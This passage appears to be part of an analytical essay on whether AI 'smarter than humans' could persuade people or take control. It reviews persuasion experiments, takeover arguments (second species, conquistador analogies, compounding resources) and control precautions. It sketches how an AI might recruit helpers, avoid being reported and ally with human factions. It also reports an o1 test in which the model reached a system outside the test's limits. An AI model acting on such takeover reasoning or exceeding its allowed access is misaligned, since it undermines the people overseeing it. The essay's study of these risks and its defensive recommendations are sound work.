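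The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to elite debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still beat them. Later, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place, but it beat them again in the rematch.

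| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The leads vary a little depending on how the calculation pools the experiments.)

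The differences among skilled people are small. The elite debaters moved opinion only about one point more than the best online workers. Among the 275 people who took part in the first two experiments, the most persuasive moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, four points less than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in a thousand new persuaders from any of these groups would outperform the AI.

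Even so, the AI often failed to persuade people, as we would expect if it were smarter than us only on the degree definition. Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

We also can't assume that a more intelligent machine will be more persuasive. Among people, intelligence and persuasiveness seem only loosely connected. In the Swedish data that Barak and Edelman use, members of parliament, who have to win votes, score lower on intelligence tests than doctors. One of Hanania's readers says that skill at manipulation doesn't seem closely tied to IQ, and that people aren't powerless against manipulators with high IQs.

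The connection can be weak in machines too. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a small model with 8 billion parameters a second model that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, presumably without making it better at mathematics. The small model was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model.

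### Why the AI won

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and sent them almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as little as the debaters and wait about as long before replying. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

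Writing more seems to have helped mainly because it let the AI make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they changed people's opinions, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims, so false claims seem to have helped too. This is a correlation, and we don't know whether each claim persuades people a little or whether a long list just makes a case look strong.

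Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence, and at human speed the AI was about as persuasive as well-prepared debaters. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that it was AI+ at persuasion. The distinction between speed and intelligence may make little practical difference to an opponent who has to answer 300 words of argument in every message.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) lists other advantages an AI might have even if it understood people no better than we do. It can draft many replies and send the best one, it doesn't get tired, and it has no reputation to protect. The evidence for these advantages is mixed. In the 2025 experiments, choosing among drafts added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models, but only about 0.6 points for commercial ones. In 2026, the human persuaders were as effective in later conversations as in earlier ones, so tiredness made no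 visible difference.

Making models bigger has brought fairly modest gains in persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinion by about 1.6 points more. If that continued, adding 40 points would take about 25 tenfold increases in computing power, far more than anyone could supply. Better training could increase persuasion faster. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

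The more persuasive version was also less accurate, and so were models told to rely on facts and evidence. With that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% without it. But false claims don't seem to be what made it more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to use made-up information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

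### How long the effects last

A month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people for their opinions again five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

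A lasting shift of two points from one 14-minute conversation is still impressive, and because it lasted, people were probably not just saying what the researchers wanted to hear. But it is far from a permanent conversion. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day gives it hundreds of chances a year to persuade them, though each conversation may have less effect than the last.

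The people in these experiments were paid to take part, and they were talking to strangers. Outside an experiment, many would have stopped reading after the first long message. They might also have trusted a friend's advice over a stranger's, however many facts the stranger had. The experiments used only text, so they don't show how the AI would have fared against a good speaker talking to people in person.

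### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that tested both whether AI can change people's opinions and whether it can change what they do. An AI tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

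The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it won the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but won extra signatures mainly among those who did, which may be one reason for the difference. Getting people to do a small thing they already approve of is useful to a campaigner, but it is very different from overcoming their will.

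For the fourth experiment in the 2026 contest between AI and people, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. The canvassers or an AI talked to people who had received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

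So AI was about three times as effective as professionals at getting people to give away small sums. People stood to lose a pound at most, and signing a petition took a minute and led to some unwanted emails. None of these experiments shows whether AI can persuade people to make large sacrifices. Researchers could hardly test this directly, since they would have to try to persuade volunteers to give up something like their savings.

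We know without an experiment that some people can be persuaded to give up a great deal, because fraudsters talk victims into sending them everything they have and cults get members to cut themselves off from their families. An AI no better at persuasion than an ordinary fraudster could still do enormous harm if one criminal ran thousands of copies.

### A forecast about self-interest

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

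The donation experiment is the closest thing to a test of this forecast so far, and its results seem to contradict the forecast, though not conclusively. The AI clearly outperformed trained humans, and donors ended up with less money. But many people give to charity because they want to, so it isn't clear that the donors acted against their own interests. The human canvassers also worked alone, and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared answers. A team with a good file of facts might have done better.

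Narayanan and Kapoor think machines beat humans at games like chess because humans are slow. But they argue that in many other areas, chance limits what anyone can achieve, and humans are already close to that limit. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replies that we can't tell from our position how much of the world depends on chance. For example, human efforts to predict protein structure had stalled at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

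The debaters' results partly support both sides. AI moved opinion further in a short conversation than humans did, so humans were evidently not close to the limit of how far such a conversation can move it. But the AI's advantage came from its speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor had acknowledged that humans are weak in this respect.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years, AI will begin improving itself until it is so capable that any estimate of its limits is irrelevant. Even if that happens, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about AI that is only somewhat better than today's. They doubt that the usual idea of superintelligence makes sense, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether a far more capable machine is coming.

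### Some people and one chosen person

Suppose an AI sends messages asking people to do something risky, such as passing on a confidential file from work. One person in 100 replies, and one in 100 of those who reply eventually agrees, so the AI succeeds once in 10,000 approaches. If it approaches 100,000 people, it can expect

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 10$$

helpers. The chance that it finds at least one is

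$$1 - 0.9999^{100{,}000} \approx 0.99995,$$

which is close to certainty. But if it needs a file that only one person can open, and all it knows about that person is the average success rate, its chance is 0.01%.

The table shows what happens as the AI gets better at this, and what happens if any one of 50 people would do.

| Successes per approach | Expected helpers from 100,000 approaches | Chance with one chosen person | Chance that at least one of 50 suitable people agrees |
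|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1% | 39.5% |

Suppose one AI persuades 1 in 10,000 of the people it approaches, and another persuades 1 in 100. If each approaches 100,000 people, the first gets 10 helpers and the second gets 1,000, but a chosen person would still refuse the second AI 99% of the time. So a small increase in the chance of persuading each person can be very useful to an AI that can work with anyone who agrees, while hardly helping one that needs a particular person. The danger from a persuasive AI therefore depends partly on how many different people could do what it needs.

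The AI could try the same person again, but that might not help. A success rate of one in 10,000 could mean that everyone has that chance of giving in on each attempt, so about 7,000 attempts would give the AI a 50% chance of persuading any given person. Or it could mean that one person in 10,000 would agree at once and nobody else ever would, so asking again would be pointless. Real people are probably somewhere in between, and most of those who have refused a hundred times did so partly because they are hard to persuade.

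People who refuse may also report the message. If one in 1,000 of them does, 100,000 approaches produce about ten helpers and a hundred reports. An AI trying to stay hidden would have to approach fewer people or make its requests look innocent.

We can't learn much about chosen targets from experiments that report averages. To test the claim directly, researchers would need to name a person and an action in advance, then give the AI plenty of time to try to persuade that person. Even if the AI succeeded, they would learn only about the people and actions they tried.

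### Getting a cat into a carrier

If machines could be as far above us as we are above animals, a natural comparison is how much we can persuade animals to do. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski asks how the physicist Stephen Hawking would get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could spend his whole career studying feline psychology and still not talk the cat into it. Cegłowski defends using a physically disabled person as the example by pointing out that an AI on a server would have no body and would have to achieve its goals by talking to people.

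Cegłowski then imagines Einstein attempting the same task. Einstein could at least pick up the cat, but he would be using force, not intelligence, and Cegłowski thinks the cat could resist fairly well. He concludes that even an AI with a body might struggle to get us to do what it wants.

Most owners do get their cats to the vet. They leave the carrier open for a few days with food inside, wrap the cat in a towel, or close the doors so it can't hide. Hawking could have asked somebody else to do it. So the example is good evidence against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent mind can talk anyone into anything. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that such a mind could get someone to do something by other means, because humans mostly move animals with lures, training and force.

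All of these methods have limits, so we can't get a chosen animal to do whatever we want, even if it is far less intelligent than we are. A lure works only if it offers something the animal already wants. Training works only for things the animal can learn, so we can teach a dog to fetch a newspaper but not to read it. We can force a cat into a carrier, but we can't force it to be happy there.

Much of our power over pets also comes from controlling their surroundings. A wildcat in a forest is probably no more intelligent than a pet cat, but it is much harder to get into a box, because nobody controls its food or where it can go. An AI that controlled someone's income, news and front door could influence that person in similar ways. But such an AI would already have much of the power that persuasion was supposed to give it.

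Language makes people easier to manipulate than cats in one respect, since we can't tell a cat that its carrier is a new bed. A fraudster can tell an office worker that an urgent payment is for the company's lawyers. People who misunderstand what they are doing may do things they would never do knowingly. They also seem to be poor at noticing falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with people's sense that the persuader had lied.

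Language and reasoning also protect us. Cegłowski imagines visitors in strange robes who arrive at your door and argue that a UFO is coming. Even if you can't find a flaw in their argument, you can decline to join them, because everything else you know suggests that they belong to a cult. A person can also decide in advance never to reveal a password or send money to a stranger, no matter how good the reason sounds, whereas a mouse can't adopt a rule against peanut butter or warn other mice about traps.

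Such a rule works only if people recognise when it applies. Someone who refuses all requests from strangers could still be fooled by an AI that impersonates their boss, or persuaded by a friend whom the AI has already persuaded. Labelling messages as AI-generated may not help much because, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, researchers have not found that the labels make them less persuasive.

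Cegłowski also argues that if the gap in intelligence is big enough, an AI might not be able to think like a human, just as we can't think like a cat. This is possible, but language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including diaries, love letters and arguments, and we have no similar record from cats. An AI also may not need to think like us to influence us, just as a person can design a mousetrap knowing only what mice eat and where they run.

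### Xi Jinping and the Kansas City Chiefs

Hanania offers a harder test than a cat. He asks whether any amount of intelligence could make Xi Jinping resign as leader of China, move to America and dream of playing cornerback for the Kansas City Chiefs, an American football team. He says the probability is "literally zero" and that intelligence won't change it, "at least on the scales we're used to".

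If "smarter" refers to the kind of differences found among people, he is surely right in practice. No human persuader has done anything close to this, and the best debaters in the 2026 experiments moved opinion only a few points more than ordinary people did. An AI somewhat better than the best human would also have essentially no chance.

But the reader who agreed with Hanania about manipulation and IQ also argued that we can't understand what a mind with an IQ of 1,000 could think of. IQ is a scale for humans, so a score of 1,000 has no defined meaning, but the argument only requires a mind far beyond ours. Such a mind might be able to model a person closely enough to predict their reaction to each sentence. Nobody has ever met one, so the failures of human persuaders are weak evidence of what it could do.

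An AI with a good enough model of Xi could rehearse thousands of conversations with it, start the real one with whatever worked best, and update the model after each of Xi's replies. Today's systems already do this in a very crude way when they generate a dozen replies and send the one that a second model predicts will be most persuasive.

So far, knowing more about the target has made models only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models personal information, such as people's initial views and their reasons for holding them. In some cases they also trained models on details such as age and political party. On average, this increased the effect on opinion by only 0.4 points. But a model that has a paragraph about someone's views and a few facts about their background is still far from able to predict their every reaction. A secretive head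 of state would also reveal much less about himself than most people do.

Even a perfect model would help only if something Xi could hear or read would have the desired effect. If nothing would, a more intelligent persuader could not find it, just as no chess player can find a winning move in a position that has none. Experience can't easily rule out that such a message exists, because humans have tried almost none of the possible ones. The AI in the 2026 experiments wrote nearly 1,800 words in a typical conversation, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows more than $10^{7{,}000}$ sequences of that length. However, nearly all of them are gibberish, and their number is no evidence that any would work.

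Some psychologists have suggested that there are hard limits to how far people can be persuaded. Human minds do have weaknesses that don't depend on stupidity. For example, most people still see an optical illusion after someone has explained it to them. But no known illusion makes anyone give up their career, and we have no evidence of a verbal equivalent that would.

Some parts of Hanania's example are also harder to bring about than others. Leaders sometimes resign and leave their countries, usually because they are ill or because others force them out. An AI might cause this without persuading the leader of anything. But it could not force him to dream of playing for the Chiefs, because threats and bribes can change what someone does without changing what he wants.

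Desires can sometimes be changed without argument. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite with no intelligence, can make infected mice less afraid of cats. A superintelligence might find a physical way to change a person's desires, which would make Hanania's "literally zero" too low. But that would be an achievement in brain science, and people who say a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything usually mean that it could do so with words.

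## What each meaning implies for arguments that AI could take control

An AI that couldn't talk Xi Jinping into resigning might still end up with his power by some other route. The usual argument that AI could take control of people is very short:

1. AI will be smarter than humans.
2. Smarter beings can take control of less smart ones.
3. So AI could take control of us.

The conclusion follows only if "smarter" means the same thing both times, and neither meaning makes both premises easy to believe.

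On the degree definition, we have good reason to think AI will be smarter than humans. Machines already beat the best people at chess and change more minds than champion debaters do in a short text conversation, and the measured trends haven't slowed. But among people, a small lead in intelligence doesn't bring control. The cleverest physicists, for example, work for governments rather than run them, so it is hard to believe that a small lead would let AI take control.

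The extreme definition makes it much easier to believe that smarter beings can take control. Humans already decide which forests chimpanzees keep. But nobody has shown that AI will ever be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees or mice. Anyone who expects this needs a further argument, for example that each generation of AI will design a much better one.

A lecture might open with a chart of AI overtaking human experts and close with a photograph of a gorilla. The chart is evidence of a small gap, and the gorilla is evidence of what happens when the gap is large, so together they don't establish anything about the AI in the chart. Philosophers call using "smarter than human" in both senses equivocation. The same mistake is easier to spot in "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark."

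The word "could" is also ambiguous. People of no unusual intelligence have become dictators, so perhaps a slightly smarter AI could too. If the conclusion means only that, it gives us no more reason to fear AI than to fear people who want to seize power. An argument for special precautions has to show that AI would be more likely to succeed than they are, or that we would find it harder to recover if it did.

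Nor does the argument explain why an AI would want control. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that controlling the universe would help with almost any goal, including her own goal of finding romance, but that it is so difficult and expensive that it is hardly ever worth considering. AI systems with ordinary goals would be different only if they found taking over radically easier than we do. So the size of the gap affects whether an AI would try to take control as well as whether it would succeed. (Some people want power for its own sake, and an AI might too, in which case it could try even if the odds were poor.)

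### The second species argument

The comparison with animals is the basis of the second species argument. As AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets it out, humans dominate other animals because we are more cognitively capable. If another "species" with greater abilities appeared, we would lose control over the future, and AI is going to be that species. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which covers human extinction and anything comparably bad.)

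In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the gorilla problem. He asked whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines of "substantially greater intelligence". Gorillas lost much of their forest because people wanted timber and farmland, and mountain gorillas have since recovered somewhat because other people decided to protect them. The gorillas had no part in either decision. An AI could similarly ruin us without being hostile to us.

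Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In a BBC radio interview that December, he asked how many cases we know of in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent. The only one he could think of was a baby controlling its mother, and he noted that it took a lot of evolution to make that possible.

Hinton's remark that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones is roughly right if he meant a large gap in intelligence, but not if he meant any gap at all, because millions of people are more intelligent than their bosses. The remark is therefore good evidence only about machines far more intelligent than us. His exception is a baby controlling its mother. Babies get their way because their mothers care about them, not by outwitting them, so what a more intelligent being wants may matter more than how intelligent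 it is.

AI Impacts gives two counterexamples: elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them in any sense, and calculators are better than us at sums but don't dominate anyone. It also quotes a version of the argument that avoids both problems. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that AI will one day surpass us at the particular kinds of work that let us gain and keep control. Elephants can't organise armies or invent pesticides any more than moths can, so on this version we wouldn't expect them to dominate moths.

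Ngo's version of the argument is the best because it specifies which abilities matter. But we need evidence about each of them, and they may not be enough to take control, because some control doesn't come from being good at a task. A landlord, for example, controls a flat by owning it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the second species argument but calls it "very far from airtight logic". His version begins by assuming that AI would be like a second advanced species that is "more powerful than humans". This avoids the equivocation, but only by assuming the greater power that people usually try to infer from intelligence.

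In a 2015 talk, Bostrom responded to the common objection that we could always switch a dangerous AI off. He asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals hadn't flicked humanity's off switch, and answered that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them. He argued that a superintelligence could do this much better than we can.

But chimpanzees didn't build us. They never had the chance to lock up early humans, test thousands of them and get rid of the troublesome ones before any escaped. People can do all of this with AI. How much it helps depends on how much smarter the AI is than people. A chimpanzee testing humans would have had no idea what to look for, but people can understand a good deal of what a slightly smarter machine does, especially with help from other machines.

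Even an enormous gap in intelligence doesn't bring complete control. People have been trying to get rid of rats for centuries, and most cities still have plenty. But rats have no say in what happens to the city, and few of us would be satisfied if humans survived in the same position.

### Playing against something far better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the extreme case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They define superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and "steering", or getting the outcomes it wants, wherever there is enough room for improvement. This definition is closer to Good's "far surpass" than to AI++, since it doesn't require a gap as large as the one between humans and mice.

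*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that a superintelligence would have limits, but argues that this doesn't mean AI will stop improving near the human range. Human intelligence also has many limits, and people still reached the Moon.

People who argue that a superintelligence could take control don't claim to know how it would defeat us. If you play chess against someone far better than you, you can't predict their moves, but you can be confident that you will lose. This is a fair answer to people who won't worry until somebody describes the AI's exact plan.

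But chess players start with equal pieces. If the best program in the world had only its king, it couldn't beat even a beginner, because a lone king can't give checkmate. If it were missing only its queen, it would beat a beginner easily but might lose to a grandmaster. To predict the result, we have to know what each side starts with as well as how well it plays. A new AI has no property or legal rights, and it runs on computers that belong to someone else.

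Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the world, unlike a chessboard, has no fixed set of pieces. An AI might earn money, recruit helpers or invent a technology that we didn't know was possible. This reply is quite convincing for a machine far smarter than us, because we would struggle to predict what it could use. It is less convincing for a machine slightly better than our best scientists, who seldom transform the world's technology on their own.

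### Why the cleverest people don't rule

Grace mainly objects to the idea that a small lead would be enough for AI to take control. She uses "superhuman" to mean only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from overseas. Bob is less clever than Alice, but he can do more because he benefits from cumulative culture and lives among people who cooperate on a huge scale.

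Grace also doubts that intelligence brings people great power within one society. By her account, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people with an average IQ, which is a benefit but far short of taking control. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She also notes that many people who become very successful through their mental abilities, such as comedians and songwriters, do so by displaying them. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make choices about the world, less often become extremely rich or famous.

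She infers that someone twice as clever as everyone else would just be able to buy more of the technology already for sale, and would not have technology twice as good. Her example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. She says that anyone who expects a machine slightly cleverer than a person to make even better weapons alone is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

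Copying could make up for much of that factor. If an AI thought ten times as fast as a person and its owner ran 10,000 copies, together they would do as much thinking as

$$10 \times 10{,}000 = 100{,}000$$

people. This overstates what they could do, because most people on the Manhattan Project built and ran factories, and thinking faster doesn't pour concrete. Still, her objection is much stronger against a single machine than against a large population of them. Grace largely agrees. She thinks AI systems are probably better than us at absorbing information and coordinating, and that whether they could take over depends on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it they direct at taking over.

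She also mentions an exception. Suppose many mathematicians can solve problems of level 9, but nobody can solve one of level 10, alone or together. The first AI that can is only slightly better than the best mathematician but has surpassed everyone put together. Similarly, a machine slightly smarter than our best scientists might find an idea for a terrible weapon that is just beyond their reach, though nobody knows whether such an idea exists.

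People sometimes reply that humans are too similar for comparisons between them to tell us much. Even if intelligence matters more than anything else, we wouldn't see its effect in a population where everyone has almost the same amount. Grace responds with the example of chess, where the best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart. She puts the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random at 400 to 2,800 points, based on guesses from an online forum. So the human range could be five times as wide as the gap between random play and an amateur, or narrower than that gap. This is weak evidence that humans differ a lot, and it is no evidence about how much power a machine far outside our range would have.

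Grace's strongest comparison may be with companies. A large company pursues goals such as profit, which don't quite match anyone's idea of a good world, and it can do things far beyond any individual. If we replace "AI" with "companies" in the usual argument, it seems to show that companies will destroy us. Companies cause real problems, but people have mostly kept them under control.

One could reply that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or stop work at the end of the day. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that being more capable than any individual is not enough for a takeover. They also have to explain how a group of AI systems would avoid a company's weaknesses. Perhaps the copies would never refuse each other's orders, but that is a claim about their loyalty rather than their intelligence.

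### Whether a small lead would grow

Someone who accepts these objections could still argue that a slightly smarter AI will soon lead to a vastly smarter one. This is Chalmers's amplification argument, which fails if the gains shrink too quickly from one generation to the next.

Even if the gains don't shrink, a slightly smarter AI that wanted power would have a reason not to build its successor. It could lose control to the successor, just as humans could lose control to AI in the gorilla problem. It might go ahead if it knew how to give the successor the right goals, or if it didn't notice the danger. Its human developers might also go ahead, as they have so far.

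An AI could also gain power over time without getting any smarter. Grace imagines Charlotte, who is more intelligent, and David, who has more of everything else, such as money and allies. She knows of no reason to think that Charlotte must eventually win. But there is a simple case in which she would. If David starts with $R$ times Charlotte's resources, and hers grow at a yearly rate of $c$ while his grow at a lower rate of $d$, she catches up after

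$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln\left(\frac{1+c}{1+d}\right)}$$

years. If David starts with 1,000 times as much and grows 5% richer each year, while Charlotte grows 8% richer, she needs about 245 years. If she grows 50% richer each year, she needs only about 19.

A permanent advantage in growth eventually overcomes any head start, but if the advantage is slight, this takes a very long time. Meanwhile, David can copy Charlotte's methods, tax her or refuse to deal with her. Charlotte also gets ahead only if she keeps what she earns. Grace points out that an AI's earnings would probably go to its owners, so the AI might work brilliantly for decades without getting richer.

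### Conquerors who were no more intelligent

Kokotajlo thinks a small lead could be enough without either kind of growth. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk based on his earlier posts, he objects to a model of military takeover that he considers simplistic, in which nobody can take over unless they are stronger than everyone else combined. His counterexamples are three conquests from the early sixteenth century.

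- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later.
- **Francisco Pizarro** captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, and the Spanish took the Inca capital the following year.
- **Afonso de Albuquerque** seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

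There is no reason to think the conquerors were more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had better weapons, but this advantage was much smaller in the Indian Ocean than in America. They also had useful experience. The Portuguese had been raiding and building forts along the African coast for decades, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. The Incas had never dealt with anyone like Pizarro.

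Most importantly, the conquerors had allies. At the siege of Tenochtitlan, the Spanish were a tiny minority of their own army, which consisted mainly of people from Tlaxcala and elsewhere who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. An AI might similarly advise one human faction in a struggle with another, until the winners could no longer manage without it. For most of its course, the struggle would look like a conflict between humans.

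Critics object that the Spanish conquests owed much to disease. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan in 1520, before the siege. An epidemic had probably also killed the previous Inca emperor, whose death set off a civil war between his sons. Suppose a conqueror is outnumbered 10,000 to one, and disease then kills 90% of the defenders. He is still outnumbered 1,000 to one, so the deaths alone don't explain how he wins. But a society that loses most of its people may also lose its leaders and its ability to organise, which would weaken it by far more than 90%. Disease also can't explain Albuquerque's victories in the Indian Ocean. After reading several history books, Kokotajlo reported that his overall opinion had not changed.

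A more serious problem is that we remember the expeditions that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them are known to have survived. The conquests show that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes defeat a huge society, but not how often it will. Japan's technology was far worse than that of the Americans whose warships arrived in 1853, but unlike the Incas, Japan had time to study the newcomers. It modernised within a few decades and kept its independence.

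AI systems would lack some of the conquerors' advantages. None has experience of taking over a country, and reading about Cortés may be a poor substitute. They also couldn't retreat to a ship, because they depend on data centres that people can find and disconnect. But they would have advantages Cortés lacked, including speed and the ability to be copied exactly. Cortés had to fight other Spaniards halfway through his campaign. Copies of one AI might cooperate much better, but they would share weaknesses, so a trick that worked on one would probably work on all.

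These conquests support the worry that machines only slightly better than us could take control. But weapons, experience, allies and luck seem to explain the conquests without any difference in intelligence, so being smarter may have little to do with the outcome.

### Arguing from power instead

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) propose splitting intelligence into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and arguing from power instead of intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. On this view, an AI can be extremely capable and still have little power, because people and organisations decide what it may do. Kapoor made a similar point on a Carnegie Endowment podcast.

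*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) shows how easily people confuse the two. Patel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that it would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. But if intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent.

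Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outthink all humans. Even without a coup, people could lose control if companies without human staff ended up running most of the economy.

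oliviahelens replies to Patel that powerful people do use exceptional intelligence, because they hire the physicists. An AI could similarly hire people and other AIs. This is true, but the physicists still don't run the government. Their intelligence adds to the power of whoever employs them, so an AI would first need to be the employer to benefit in the same way. One of Patel's readers makes the better objection that great scientific understanding and political skill rarely occur together in people, but nothing prevents one AI from having both and using them in thousands of cooperating copies.

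The AI Futures Project defends the word "intelligence" by recommending a joke paper that uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. There may be no good answer to whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is larger. Similarly, it may make no sense to ask whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew.

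This is a good defence of the extreme definition against the charge that it is meaningless, but it doesn't answer the point about power. Mozart was far more intelligent than any tree shrew, yet he worked for an emperor who couldn't compose as well as he could.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI. oliviahelens replies that this is approximately true by construction. If we always compare AI with a person who has the same AI, every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the person. Grace gives a more careful version of their argument. An AI that made art on its own initiative would be much faster than an artist from 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist from late 2022 with AI tools. Similarly, a person with a calculator handles a big financial decision about as well as one who can multiply in their head.

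A person with an AI is stronger than the AI alone only if the AI works toward the person's goals. A calculator never tries to mislead its user, but an AI with different goals might, and its help may put it in control if people rely on it. They could ask a different AI to check its work, which is useful as long as the two AIs don't share the same goals.

Whether people keep power also depends on whether they choose to. Grace observes that AI systems may not get property, votes or positions of trust, and that employers have good reason to be wary of workers whose values they can't verify. The AI Futures Project expects people to be less careful than that, because the boldest users determine how quickly a technology spreads. Hospitals took years to adopt specialised prediction software, for example, but one study found 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In a survey of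 government employees, 51% said they used AI daily or several times a week.

Stated in terms of power, the argument is that people will give AI systems more and more control over money, weapons, software and decisions, and may later be unable to take it back. This version doesn't use the word "smarter", so it can't shift between the word's meanings. We can also check it over time by counting the systems that can move money or change important software without a person's approval. A fairly stupid system that controls missiles could do more damage than a brilliant one that can only answer questions about literature. Intelligence still matters, because people are more tempted to hand decisions to a capable machine and find it harder to notice when it misuses that control.

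### Precautions against each kind of machine

An AI can gain access it isn't supposed to have without being much smarter than humans. OpenAI's system card for o1, its 2024 model, describes a hacking exercise in which the target had failed to start. The model got the answer anyway through the computer running the test, which it wasn't meant to be able to reach. It did no harm and wasn't trying to take control of anyone, but it got past the limits of the test while still worse than people at many things.

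If AI is going to be smarter than us only on the degree definition, the most urgent measures are those a bank would take against a clever and possibly dishonest employee. Developers and users can give each system access only to what its task requires, record what it does and have people or other AI systems check the records. They can also keep copies of a system from communicating freely and require human approval for irreversible actions. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss such auditing and monitoring, and recommend resilience as the main defence against catastrophe. For example, a hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is better protected whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or an AI.

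Researchers can test these measures by asking a strong AI, or a team of people with AI tools, to get past them. If the attackers succeed, someone can fix the weakness before a real system exploits it. The tests are informative because the attackers are about as capable as the machines the measures are meant to contain.

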